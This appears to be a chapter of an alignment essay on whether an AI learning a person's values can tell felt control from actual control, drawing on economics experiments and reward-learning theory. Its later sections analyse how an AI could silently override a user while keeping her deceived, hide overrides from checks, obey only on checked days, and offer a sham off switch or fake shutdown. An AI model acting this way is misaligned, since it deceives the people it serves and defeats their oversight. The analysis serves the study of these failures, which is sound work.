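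"Self-reliance" is also a label for what remains after subtraction, so it could include any motive that doesn't require another person. Ferreira and colleagues ran additional treatments to test one such motive, a dislike of leaving things to chance, and found it was not significant.

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) reached a different conclusion. In their experiment, one player bid in an auction for the right to make a choice that affected both players. If the bid failed, the other player chose. The researchers varied how much freedom the right gave the bidder over his own payoff, how much power it gave him over the other player's, and how much it protected him from the other player's interference. They also measured each bidder's attitude to risk separately, because a high bid both secures the decision and reduces uncertainty.

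Beyond its practical value, the decision right was worth about 20 per cent of the difference between the best and worst payoffs to participants. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of them, depending on the treatment and the statistical model. Evidence for a love of freedom or power was weak. Neri and Rommeswinkel also point to earlier experiments by Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in which people wanted a larger premium to let another person determine their payoff than to let a random device determine it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser themselves attributed this to a fear of betrayal.

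Both studies found that power matters little, but they reached different conclusions about independence from other people. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that wanting to carry out a decision one has already made may crowd out the desire for independence. In their experiment, principals planned the project before finding out whose plan would count, so if they lost control, their own plan was discarded. Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders named a price before making their choice, so they had no plan to lose. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

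The disagreement matters for Ana because no other person overrides her. If people mainly dislike interference by others, she might mind an AI's override less than a human's, unless she thinks of the AI as someone with wishes of its own. If people mainly want their own decisions carried out, an AI's override takes away what they value. Ana's situation is closer to the experiment in France and Japan because she has already pressed a button when the AI ignores her.

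Neri and Rommeswinkel define a person as experiencing freedom when their "type", here their preferences, causes their outcome. Under silent override, Ana's preferences do cause the outcome, since the AI would carry out the other option if her standards favoured it, but her press has no effect. Their informal account avoids this problem by also requiring that a person with other preferences could act differently and so get a different result. An AI that rewarded only the link between preferences and outcomes could treat a perfectly informed override as a form of freedom.

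### Paying for authorship

In *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, Lübbecke and Schnedler (2020) removed the practical benefit of control. Their participants solved a problem and could then reject help they did not need. Although rejecting it was costly and did not change the result, 20 per cent insisted on their own solution.

To find out why, the researchers varied what the person who interfered could learn about the participant. Participants wanted to have produced the solution themselves, and they wanted the other person to know this. They did not seem to be trying to prove that they could find the right answer. An AI that looked only at results would miss the desire to have produced the solution, because that desire concerns how the result came about. A false impression might satisfy the desire for the other person to know, since it concerns what someone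 else believes.

The 20 per cent figure is not comparable with the 83 per cent in Zurich. The Zurich method counts anyone whose premium is above zero, while the 20 per cent leaves out participants who value authorship a little but accept help because rejecting it costs more than authorship is worth to them.

### How much control is enough

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found little sign that people want as much actual control as possible. Participants could use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts or rely on their own. They were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, but a small permitted adjustment was about as attractive as a larger one. In the joystick experiments, felt control similarly did not clearly fall until automation took over almost everything.

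One explanation is that a small adjustment is enough to make people feel in control. But people could also value actual control without caring much about how much they have, just as someone may want a vote without wanting ten. The two explanations lead to the same prediction as long as the permitted adjustment really works.

Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, in *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*, varied control in finer steps. People first decided whether to choose between two pictures themselves or take a picture the computer had selected. The picture then paid out money with some probability. When the best picture paid equally well either way, the 58 participants opted to choose for themselves 64 per cent of the time. They did so even when one picture always paid and the other never did, so choosing could only introduce mistakes.

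In a second experiment, with 36 people, the better of the two pictures they could choose paid out 75 per cent of the time. As the researchers raised the payout rate of the computer's picture from 75 to 85 and then 95 per cent, the share of free choices fell from 68 to 49 and then 39 per cent. They estimated that people would be indifferent when the computer's picture paid out 88 per cent of the time, or 17 per cent more often than the better free one.

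The same people then did a version in which every picture gave a reward 75 per cent of the time, so nothing they did could affect their chances. The computer sometimes swapped the selected picture for the other one, equally often whether the person or the computer had selected it. People opted to pick for themselves 70 per cent of the time when there were no swaps, 67 per cent when the computer swapped 15 per cent of picks, and 64 per cent when it swapped 30 per cent.

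When the computer swaps 30 per cent of picks, people lose 60 per cent of their actual control over the picture. Picking the left picture produces it 70 per cent of the time, but picking the right one also produces the left one 30 per cent of the time. A person's pick therefore changes the probability of getting the left picture by 40 percentage points, compared with 100 when there are no swaps. The preference for choosing fell by only 30 per cent, from 20 points above an even split to 14.

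Participants could see every swap on the screen, so their felt control probably fell along with their actual control. Since no picture was better than another, the control they chose made no difference to their earnings. They may not have realised this, as their later choices suggested that they were still looking for patterns in the rewards, but only when the computer had carried out their own pick.

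*Controllable Complementarity* comes close to testing whether people still prefer an adjustable AI partner when it departs from its settings. Participants played a cooking game with an AI and could encourage it to do particular jobs, such as delivering dishes, or discourage it from doing them. After each round, they rated the partner on a 21-point scale and also rated how well it had followed its settings. When the partner seemed to follow its settings about as well as average, participants rated an adjustable one 0.94 points more effective and 0.83 points more enjoyable than one whose settings they could see but not change. These advantages shrank by 0.18 and 0.16 points for each point lower that participants rated the partner on following its settings. At that rate, both advantages would disappear at about five points below average.

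The preference therefore weakens when people think the partner is ignoring them. But the researchers did not deliberately make the partner disobey, and they measured obedience by the players' own impressions. Some players may have rated a partner as obedient because they enjoyed working with it. If a partner had ignored its settings without anyone noticing, these ratings would not have dropped.

### How large the weight should be, and for whom

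The Zurich premium of 16.7 per cent, applied to the 0.7 a day that Ana gets when the AI obeys her, gives a weight of about 0.12. Neri and Rommeswinkel's figure of 20 per cent of the stakes gives 0.2. Both weights are below 0.3, the level above which the AI obeys Ana instead of openly overriding her.

With either weight, an AI that always knew better should override Ana, but one that was right only 80 per cent of the time should obey her. The weight of 0.5 in the example is therefore higher than these experiments support. People may care more about decisions in their own lives than about points in a laboratory, though, and no participant was asked to give up a decision permanently.

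Bartling and colleagues found that doubling the payoffs roughly doubled the premium. This suggests a weight that grows in proportion to the stakes, which would protect Ana's choice equally well in small and large decisions. The evidence covers only a doubling of fairly small sums, so extending the pattern to decisions about someone's health or savings is a guess.

The premium also varied widely between people in the Zurich study, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points, almost as large as the average premium. Suppose premiums follow a bell curve with this mean and spread. A perfect AI would improve Ana's results by 43 per cent, and only about one person in twenty would have a premium that large. An AI that was right 80 per cent of the time would improve them by 14 per cent, and slightly more than half of people would rather keep the decision. A single weight would therefore be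 wrong for many people.

Some of these differences seem stable. Principals who paid more for control in one of the ten games tended to pay more in the others, though the relationship was only moderate. Ferreira and colleagues found a positive average premium in 89 per cent of their principals and similar consistency.

The preference for control can also reverse. When Munuera and colleagues fitted learning models to each person's choices, 28 per cent of the participants in the first experiment seemed to give extra weight to the worst possible outcome of choosing for themselves. These people mostly liked choosing when both pictures were rewarded equally often, but avoided it as the gap between the good and bad pictures grew, even though they rarely picked the bad one. For most of them, the best model still included a fixed bonus for rewards obtained by free choice, which works much like an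 autonomy term. Someone who hands over a decision may therefore value control but also fear making a mistake.

### Why truthful experiments cannot separate felt and actual control

None of these prices shows which kind of control people were buying. Suppose a principal values actual control at a and felt control at f. She knows whether she has kept the decision or delegated it, so she has both kinds of control if she keeps it and neither if she delegates. Her premium for keeping it is therefore a + f. A premium of 17 points could reflect actual control alone, felt control alone, or any mix of the two.

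Ferreira and colleagues varied who else was involved in the decision, and Neri and Rommeswinkel varied which payoffs it affected, but in both experiments people had accurate information about their own rights. Someone who wanted only the experience of implementing her decision would therefore have produced the same results as someone who wanted actual control, which is what "a desire to implement one's decision" seems to describe. Larger samples, higher stakes and more countries would measure the combined value of felt and actual control more precisely without separating the two.

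This is partly a result of good experimental practice. Economists generally avoid deceiving participants, because a price means little if people doubt what they are buying. Some psychologists did use deception to separate felt control from actual control, as in the experiments with electric shocks and the social media feed, but they measured the effects of a false belief. Participants could not say whether they would have preferred actual control, because they believed they already had it. To reveal that preference, people would have to choose between options that differ in only one kind of control, and understand the difference when choosing.

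### Evidence that bears on the difference

Bartling and colleagues asked their principals how much they would pay to roll the dice that settled their payoffs, instead of watching the experimenter roll them. Rolling the dice would have involved them in the process without giving them any influence over the result, and 91 per cent would pay nothing for it. But most of them presumably knew that it makes no difference who rolls, in which case rolling would not have made them feel in control either. The result shows that people place little value on involvement that obviously has no effect. It leaves open what they would pay for involvement that made them feel in control without giving them any actual control.

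Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi (2017), in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice*, compared real choices with illusory ones that participants could mistake for real. Students played a game in which they charged a weapon by pressing a key rapidly. Some weapons needed 11 to 20 presses and others 21 to 30, and only a subtle difference in colour distinguished them. A real choice offered one weapon of each kind, while an illusory choice offered two of the same kind, which left the player unable to affect the effort required.

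In two experiments that offered no real choices, players did not like the weapons more or succeed more often when they had an illusory choice than when they had no choice. Another experiment mixed in some real choices, using weapons of the same colours. Players then did slightly better after an illusory choice than after no choice (95.5 per cent success against 93.6 per cent with the harder weapons), but they still did not like the weapons more.

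The experiments don't establish that people respond to actual control and see through the illusion, because they measured liking and success at the game, not how much control the players felt. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues suggest that an illusory choice may not have been enough to make people feel in control of an effortful task. If so, the first experiments show that this particular illusion failed, but they provide little evidence about the value of one that succeeds. The last experiment suggests that a few real choices can make empty ones more effective. That evidence is fragile, because the difference was small and an analysis that included the real choices found no significant effect of choice.

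People's opinions about hidden influence are more direct evidence that they care about something besides results and feelings. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) asked people in several countries about government policies that steer choices without removing options. Some objected to being steered even when the outcome would be the same, and a common complaint was that such policies are manipulative. Someone who cared only about the outcome and how choosing feels would have little reason to object to influence she would never notice.

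This evidence is limited. The respondents knew about the influence because the survey described it, and they may have imagined how they would feel on discovering it. They may also have distrusted governments, or worried about what the same methods could do in other hands. They had no money at stake when they objected, whereas Bartling's principals did. The survey also covered only steering, which changes what people choose, and not silent overrides, which ignore what they have chosen. Still, it would be surprising if people who disliked being steered were happy to be overridden.

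Lübbecke and Schnedler's participants gave up something of value to influence how a result came about. But they knew who had produced the solution, so they may have done it for the satisfaction of knowing. None of this evidence shows how much people would sacrifice for actual control if they could get a perfect illusion of it by sacrificing less, though it does make it unlikely that everyone would be indifferent between the two.

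### If only the experience matters

Some philosophers hold that a person's life can go better or worse only through her experiences. On this view, felt control is the part worth having, and actual control is valuable because it usually produces good results and the feeling of being in charge. The view fits much of the evidence. Believing they had control reduced people's stress even when they had none, and a little control often satisfied them as much as more did. Actual control can also be a burden to someone who dreads making a mistake. If Ana is happier and better off under silent override and never finds out, someone who holds this view has to explain what she has lost.

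The best-known reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. This suggests that they want more than experiences, although they may also distrust the machine or be attached to their current lives.

An AI that learns what people want only has to pursue their objectives, so it doesn't have to settle what makes a life go well. People can want things that make no difference to their experience, such as having their wills carried out after they die or having friends who are loyal in their absence. If Ana wants her button press to decide what happens, an AI that only makes her believe it does has failed to give her what she wants, even if the belief makes her just as happy. If she wants only the feeling of control, the same AI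 has served her well. She could be willing to pay for a working button in either case.

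## What a learner can infer from choices and ratings

Like the economists, an AI that watched Ana pay for a working button could work out how much she wanted control, but not whether she wanted to feel in control or to actually be in control. Asking her to rate the AI would not solve this, because people can only rate what they believe happened.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Reward learning means inferring an objective from people's behaviour. A learner needs a set of candidate objectives and a model of how someone with each objective would behave. It then favours the candidates that make the observed behaviour most likely. In a widely used model, Boltzmann rationality, people tend to choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Someone chooses A over B with probability

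P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 5, she picks an option that is better by 0.2 about 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose Ana's β is 5 and the AI is considering two hypotheses about her. Both give the autonomy term a weight of 0.5, but the term rewards actual control in one and felt control in the other. The AI lets her choose between the obeying policy and open override. Obeying gives her both kinds of control, so it is worth 1.2 under either hypothesis. Open override gives her neither, so it is worth 1.0 under either. She therefore picks obeying with probability 0.73 whichever hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio, the probability of her choice under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is 1, so the AI's odds don't change however often she repeats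 the choice.

Researchers call an objective "partially identifiable" when several candidates would produce the same data, however much is collected. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave. They group objectives that would produce identical data. A learner can find the right group, but the data can't distinguish between its members.

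This is harmless if every objective in the group recommends the same behaviour. While the AI can only obey Ana or openly override her, obeying is best under both hypotheses. The hypotheses conflict once it can override her silently, which is worth 1.0 if she values actual control and 1.5 if she values felt control. Skalse and colleagues show that even ideal comparisons between short sequences of events place no constraint on the reward for anything that was impossible during training. They also prove that, if rewards can depend on the effects of actions, many other kinds of data from one environment can leave the objective almost unconstrained in another where the same actions have different effects.

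Ana's choices reveal how much she values control. If she picks obeying 73 per cent of the time, the AI can calculate that obeying is better by 0.2 and that w is 0.5. If she picked it every time, the AI would learn only that w is above 0.3. Her mistakes are informative because, in the Boltzmann model, their frequency depends on how close the options are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this would not be true of many other kinds of error. The estimate also depends on β. If β were 10, the same choices would imply a w of 0.4. The thesis *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* argues more generally that no simple model fully captures how people's behaviour relates to their preferences.

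### A choice that separates the hypotheses

Now suppose Ana chooses between two button panels. With the real panel, the AI obeys every press. With the sham panel, it carries out the better option whatever she presses. Ana understands this when she chooses, but she knows she will later forget it and believe her panel is real. The real panel is worth 1.2 to her under both hypotheses, while the sham panel's value depends on what she wants and what she expects to believe.

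| Alternative to the real panel | Its value if she wants felt control | Its value if she wants actual control | Chance she picks the real panel if she wants felt control | Chance she picks the real panel if she wants actual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham that she will believe is real | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Sham that she will remember is a sham | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When Ana expects to forget, she is about four times as likely to choose the real panel if she values actual control as she is if she values felt control. One such choice therefore multiplies the odds that she values actual control rather than felt control by about four. Choosing the sham multiplies the odds in favour of felt control by about three.

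One choice can change what the AI does. If the AI gives each hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent, silent override has an expected value of 1.25 and obeying has 1.2, so an AI that maximised expected value would deceive her. It would obey only if it thought the chance that she wanted felt control was below 40 per cent. Seeing her choose the real panel once would lower this chance from 50 to 20 per cent and the expected value of silent override to 1.1, so the AI would then obey.

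Ana's choice provides evidence about which hypothesis is true only if she expects to forget that the panel is a sham. If she expects to remember, the panel will give her neither felt nor actual control, so it is worth 1.0 under both hypotheses. The experiments on decision rights had the same limitation.

The AI also has to know whether Ana expects to remember the truth. Suppose she wants only felt control and expects to remember, but the AI thinks she expects to forget. She will pick the real panel about seven times in ten, and the AI will count each of these choices as 4 to 1 evidence for actual control. After ten choices, it will put the odds at nearly 600 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and more data will make the error worse.

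People may also value both kinds of control. If actual control is worth *a* to Ana and felt control is worth *f*, the real panel is worth 0.7 + *a* + *f* and the sham that she will believe is real is worth 1 + *f*. The difference is *a* − 0.3, so her choice depends only on *a*. If *a* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.3, she will choose the sham 62 per cent of the time, even though she values actual control. An experimenter could measure *a* by making the AI behind the sham less accurate until Ana is indifferent between the two panels. If *a* is 0.2, she should be indifferent when that AI is right on 90 per cent of days.

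Someone who believes that only experience matters could object that Ana might pick the real panel because the thought of being deceived upsets her now, a feeling the calculation leaves out. But that feeling would be brief, while the sham would give her more good days for as long as she used it. Her present discomfort alone might therefore explain a small preference for the real panel, but a large one would be hard to explain that way.

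### Ratings follow beliefs

Companies train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a learner infers an objective from the comparisons, and further training makes the system pursue that objective. The usual theory assumes that people see everything relevant the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they see only part of it.

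In their model, G(s) is the true value of a history s to the evaluator. She sees only an observation, o, and gives each history a probability B(s | o) of having produced it. She then judges the observation by its expected value,

score(o) = sum over all histories s of B(s | o) × G(s),

and uses the Boltzmann rule to choose between two observations. Standard RLHF ignores the gap between what she saw and what happened. It gives each history the score of the observation that it produced, and so trains the system to do whatever looks best to her.

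Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In "deceptive inflation", a system looks better than the truly best policy would, and people overestimate it more than they would that policy. In "overjustification", a system makes people underestimate it less than they would the best policy, but it behaves worse. They prove that if each history always produces the same observation and the truly best policy does not look best, any inferior policy that does look best involves at least one of these failures.

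In their examples, an assistant installs software while an evaluator reads a log. In one, the assistant can hide error messages, so if a package doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or concealed a failed attempt. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough rewards the assistant for hiding errors. In another, a successful installation normally leaves no message. An evaluator who is too suspicious assumes that the assistant did nothing, so the assistant learns to produce long reports that she would rather not read.

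Both failures can happen to Ana. Suppose she values actual control at 0.5 and can tell how well each day went, but still not which option the AI carried out. If b is her confidence that the AI carried out her press, she rates the day at its outcome plus 0.5 × b. When she is certain that it did, her ratings average 1.2 if the AI obeys and 1.5 if it silently overrides her. Silent override is actually worth 1.0 to her, so this is deceptive inflation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if people overrate it by at least as much as its true value falls below the best policy's. Silent override is worth 0.2 less to Ana than obedience, and she overrates it by 0.5.

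Now suppose she is suspicious and, without proof, only 10 per cent confident that the AI obeyed. The AI can give her a daily proof, but reading it makes her 0.1 worse off. Obeying without proof then looks worth 0.75, silent override looks worth 1.05, and obeying with proof looks worth 1.1. The AI learns to provide the proof, although obeying without it would be better for her. This is overjustification, but she is better off than under silent override and keeps actual control. If she were more than 20 per cent confident without proof, silent override would look better than obeying with proof.

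Standard RLHF therefore decides between the two hypotheses about Ana. When she mistakenly gives silent override a high rating, the learner credits the rating to silent override itself. It learns the objective of someone who values felt control, even if Ana values only actual control.

### Why knowing the rater's beliefs is not enough

One remedy is to work out what people thought they were rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, but on video it appeared to be holding it, and people approved. A learner that took this mistaken belief into account could infer that people liked grasping, instead of rewarding the robot for blocking the view.

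How much this helps depends on what the feedback leaves undetermined. Lang and colleagues prove that if the learner knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, her choices determine the true value of every history, with two exceptions. They leave open a constant, which makes no difference, and any change that averages to zero under her beliefs for every possible observation. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, so an objective that strongly rewards hiding errors can still fit the data.

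Felt and actual control create the same difficulty. If Ana values actual control at a and felt control at f, and her felt control is simply her confidence b, her rating of a day is

outcome + a × b + f × b = outcome + (a + f) × b.

Ana counts actual control in proportion to how likely she thinks it is that she had it, and felt control in proportion to how sure she feels that she had it. These are the same number, b, so the learner can infer only the sum of a and f from her ratings, however many days she rates and however well it knows her beliefs. Suppose b is 0.8 and the learner switches from the actual-control hypothesis to the felt-control one. The value of being obeyed falls by 0.1 and the value of being silently overridden rises by 0.4. Ana thinks she is four times as likely to be obeyed as overridden, so the changes cancel out in her rating.

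The ambiguity disappears in some environments. Lang and colleagues assume that the value of a history is a sum of rewards for the states it passes through. This rules out many alternative objectives and, in their example with unwanted reports, leaves few enough to determine what the evaluator wants. A designer could do something similar for Ana by excluding objectives that refer to her beliefs. The learner would then infer that she valued actual control. But it would infer the same about someone who wanted only the feeling of control, because the inference would depend on the designer's assumption rather than the data.

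Even with that assumption, the estimate could be fragile. Lang and colleagues show that once the ambiguity is gone, a small enough error in the model of people's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. How small depends on the beliefs, because an event that people consider very unlikely has little effect on their ratings. Suppose Ana is 98 per cent sure that the AI obeyed her on a day that went well. If she values actual control, she should rate the day at 0.98 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 1.49. If an error of 0.01 raised her average rating to 1.50, the learner would conclude that silent override was worth 1.5 to her instead of 1.0, which is the whole difference between the two hypotheses.

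Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling in four small software-installation settings with a simulated evaluator. Belief modelling found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback there would leave the objective ambiguous. They also consider an evaluator who knows the AI's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. Her ratings would be right on average even if she observed nothing, but they call this case unrealistic. It would also rule out silent override, because Ana would know about the override.

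People don't form beliefs about every possible history, so Lang and Forré suggest modelling their beliefs about a few features. In one example, an evaluator rates code without noticing its security flaws, so an objective that rewards those flaws fits her ratings as well as the true one. If she notices a flaw in even one other sample, a learner with a correct model of her beliefs can infer how she feels about flaws, even though she misses them elsewhere. If Ana once caught the AI overriding her, her rating would likewise show how much control mattered to her. But she would lose actual and felt control in the same observation, so the learner could again infer only the sum of their values.

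Lang and Forré also propose using large pretrained models to approximate people's beliefs, but their work is theoretical. Li and colleagues object that hand-specified belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks, and instead train a separate monitor to expose deception.

A learner could use ratings to infer whether people value felt or actual control if their feelings of control differed from their beliefs about it. The dot experiments suggest that this happens, because people who knew a computer was assisting them still felt more in control when it did. If they valued that feeling, they might rate the assistance more highly than they would based on their beliefs alone. But the learner would need to measure belief and feeling separately, and allow for people also liking assistance because it makes them more successful.

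### Other evidence a learner could use

The most direct evidence comes from choices people make in advance, knowing what they will later believe. Nobody can offer Ana a panel that erases her memory, but an AI could ask her for a standing instruction. She could require it to always carry out her press, or let it override her, without telling her, when it is sure she is wrong. If she allowed overrides and later stopped thinking about the permission, her choice would closely resemble the choice between panels.

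She might refuse permission because she doubts that the AI knows better. If she thinks it is right on only 80 per cent of days, her refusal shifts the odds towards actual control by 2.3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. She might also refuse because she expects to keep wondering whether her presses worked, so that giving permission would reduce her felt control too. A learner that overlooked these reasons would overestimate how much she valued actual control.

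A learner can also use people's reactions when they discover what happened as evidence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a language model playing the shopper and giving the ratings. When the shopper rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of its purchases fell, until it would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot claimed that two products had a feature the shopper had asked for, when neither did. When the shopper saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before giving its rating, the true value rose. Liang and colleagues also report benefits in a study with human participants.

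Seeing the outcome helps a shopper because a bad purchase eventually becomes obvious, but it would not help Ana, whose days go better under silent override. If she rated the AI after seeing how her days turned out, without knowing who had made the decisions, she would favour silent override even more. To be helped, she would have to learn that the AI had ignored her presses.

She would probably be angry whether she values actual control or felt control, because the discovery shows that she lacked actual control and takes away her felt control. Asking whether she would rather not have found out would be more informative. Someone who wanted only felt control should wish that she had stayed ignorant, while someone who wanted actual control should be glad of the chance to get it back. Even then, she might want to know because she feared that the next override would be less benevolent.

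People also state principles, such as wanting to run their own lives. Most of these statements are too vague to help, because they could refer to either kind of control. It would be better to ask people whether they would mind if the AI ignored their choices, everything went well and they never found out. But people give up nothing by answering, and "yes" may sound more respectable than "no". Suppose 90 per cent of people who value actual control would say yes, along with 60 per cent of people who care only about the feeling. A yes would then multiply the odds that someone values actual control by only 1.5. The objections to hidden government influence found in surveys are evidence of this kind.

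Laws don't settle whether people want actual control over their affairs or care only about results, though they seem to be firmer evidence because societies spend resources enforcing them. Many legal systems let people cancel a contract they were deceived into signing, and a doctor who operates without consent can be liable even if the operation helps. These rules fit a desire for actual control, but they would also make sense if people cared only about results, because courts cannot easily tell benevolent deceivers from harmful ones and may do better to forbid both. Contracts are just as ambiguous. A user who accepts terms that let an AI override her may not have read them, and a customer who pays for the right to inspect the AI's records may only want reassurance.

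Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of evidence together leave less ambiguity about the objective than either alone if each can rule out objectives that the other cannot. They add that most data from a single environment seems to be ambiguous in similar ways, and that data from several environments may help more. Ana's ratings reveal a + f, and her panel choice reveals a. If her ratings give a sum of 0.5 and she becomes indifferent when the AI behind the sham is right on 90 per cent of days, then a is 0.2 and f is 0.3.

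Adding up weak evidence is less reliable. Three independent sources that each favoured actual control by 1.5 to 1 would together favour it by about 3.4 to 1, slightly less than a single choice of the real panel. But people's principles, their survey answers and the laws they live under come from the same culture, so they are not independent. A learner that treated them as independent would become too confident that people wanted actual control.

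## How an optimizer raises felt control without giving control

Suppose the learner settles on the wrong hypothesis, and the autonomy term in the AI's objective rewards Ana's felt control when what she wants is actual control. An optimizer is any system that searches for the policy with the highest score. With w at 0.5, it would find these scores:

| Policy | Score if the term rewards actual control | Score if the term rewards felt control |
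|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Open override | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Silent override | 1.0 | 1.5 |

If the term rewards felt control, silent override scores 0.3 higher than obeying. Raising w doesn't change this gap, because both policies receive the full term. At w = 5, obeying scores 5.7 and silent override scores 6.0. If the term rewarded actual control, obeying would still score 5.7 at that weight, but both kinds of override would score 1.0.

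With a felt-control term of weight w, the AI gains w a day more from a hidden override than from an open one, whereas with no autonomy term it would gain nothing by hiding the override. A designer who raised w to protect Ana's choices would therefore give the AI a stronger reason to deceive her.

### When Ana finds out

These scores assume that Ana never finds out that her press does not decide what happens. Let d be the share of days on which she knows. She has no felt control on those days, so silent override scores 1 + w × (1 − d), while obeying still scores 0.7 + w. Silent override scores higher whenever w × d is below 0.3. At a weight of 0.5, it scores higher if she knows on fewer than 60 per cent of days.

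She could catch the AI quite often without reaching that level. Suppose she could see which option it carried out, but trusted it again every morning. Silent override goes against her press on only 30 per cent of days, so it would score 1.35, still more than obeying. In practice, one discovery would probably damage her trust for longer. If she takes 100 days on average to catch the AI and then remains aware of the override for another 100, d is 0.5 and overriding still scores higher. If she remains aware for 200 days, d is two thirds and obeying scores higher.

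Finding out may also change how Ana sees the past. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people chatted for a month with a chatbot called Day. The researchers then revealed its inner workings in stages to see how this changed participants' views of who had exercised agency. But if an AI is scored each day on how much control Ana feels, it keeps its scores for earlier days even if she later revises her view of them.

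When Ana might discover an override, a larger weight can make the AI obey, but it can also make the AI hide the override better. Suppose the weight w is 3 and she would discover a silent override on 20 per cent of days. Silent override then scores 3.4 and obeying scores 3.7. If the AI found a way to reduce discovery to 5 per cent of days, silent override would score 3.85, which is higher than obeying.

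Checks that the AI can foresee make it obey Ana only on the days she can check. If she can check the AI's actions on half of all days, and the AI knows which half, it can obey her on those days and override her on the rest. This earns the full autonomy term and an average outcome of 0.85, so it scores higher than always obeying, whatever the weight on autonomy.

### Better judgement makes the illusion more profitable

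The 0.3 in the discovery condition is the AI's advantage in judgement, the difference between how often it would choose well and how often Ana does. If g stands for this advantage, the AI gains from silent override whenever w × d is below g.

| How often the AI picks the better option | Advantage over Ana (g) | Silent override pays at w = 0.5 if Ana knows on fewer than | Weight needed for obedience if Ana knows on 10% of days | Weight needed if the term rewards actual control |
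|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of days | 0.1 | 20% of days | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% of days | 0.2 | 40% of days | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100% of days | 0.3 | 60% of days | 3 | 0.3 |

The illusion pays only for a system that chooses better than Ana does.

The better the AI's judgement, the larger the weight needed to make it obey, whether the term rewards actual or felt control. Any weight above g is enough if the term rewards actual control, but if it rewards felt control, the weight has to exceed g / d, which grows without limit as Ana knows less often. When she knows on one day in a hundred, an infallible AI would need a weight of 30.

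A more capable system would probably also be better at keeping d low, because it could predict when Ana was likely to check and give her a more convincing account of what it had done. Greater capability therefore makes an override more valuable and harder to detect.

### An off switch that only seems to work

The same calculation applies to the off-switch game. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of its plan, and faced a human who decided wrongly one time in ten, expected 9.8 from going ahead and 8.9 from waiting for her decision. An autonomy term that rewarded actual control would make it wait if w were above 0.9. If the term rewarded felt control, the robot would score higher by giving her a switch that seemed to work but did nothing (9.8 + w) than by giving her a working one (8.9 + w).

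A sham off switch is hard to detect because it looks exactly like a working one until somebody presses it. In this example, the human would press it about 11 per cent of the time. Even if every press exposed the sham and the robot lost the whole autonomy term, the robot would still gain from the sham at any weight below about 8. A robot that could fake a shutdown, by going quiet and resuming later, might avoid that loss.

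The robot's uncertainty still gives the human some protection. If it were only 80 per cent sure of its plan, it would expect 6 from going ahead and 7 from waiting. It would prefer a working switch because it could learn from her decision. The sham switch becomes attractive when the robot has little left to learn from her, which is exactly when the autonomy term was meant to give it another reason to defer.

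### The incentive to act on the report

A causal graph, which uses arrows to show what influences what, makes it easier to see where the incentive to deceive comes from. When the AI obeys Ana, her choice influences the AI's score in two ways:

choice → execution → outcome → score

choice → report → belief → felt control → score

The AI decides both the execution (what it does) and the report (what it tells or shows her about what it did). Under silent override, it stops her choice from affecting the execution but lets her choice keep affecting the report. She loses actual control, which depends on her choice affecting the execution, but she still feels in control because that feeling depends only on how her choice affects the report.

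*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for this kind of incentive. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if its decision's effect on that variable, apart from the decision's other effects, changes the agent's score. The paper proves that a graph allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's score. One of its examples is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system might gain by stirring up strong emotions that make the user more predictable.

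Ana's report, belief and felt control all lie on such a path. The test shows only that an incentive is possible, and Everitt and colleagues note that it can't compare the strength of different incentives. Here the strength is easy to calculate, because if the AI carries out the better option, telling Ana the truth instead of a lie lowers its score by w. If the term rewarded actual control, there would be no arrow from felt control to the score, and lying would gain the AI nothing by that route. The AI could still have other reasons to lie, for example if Ana would switch it off on learning the truth.

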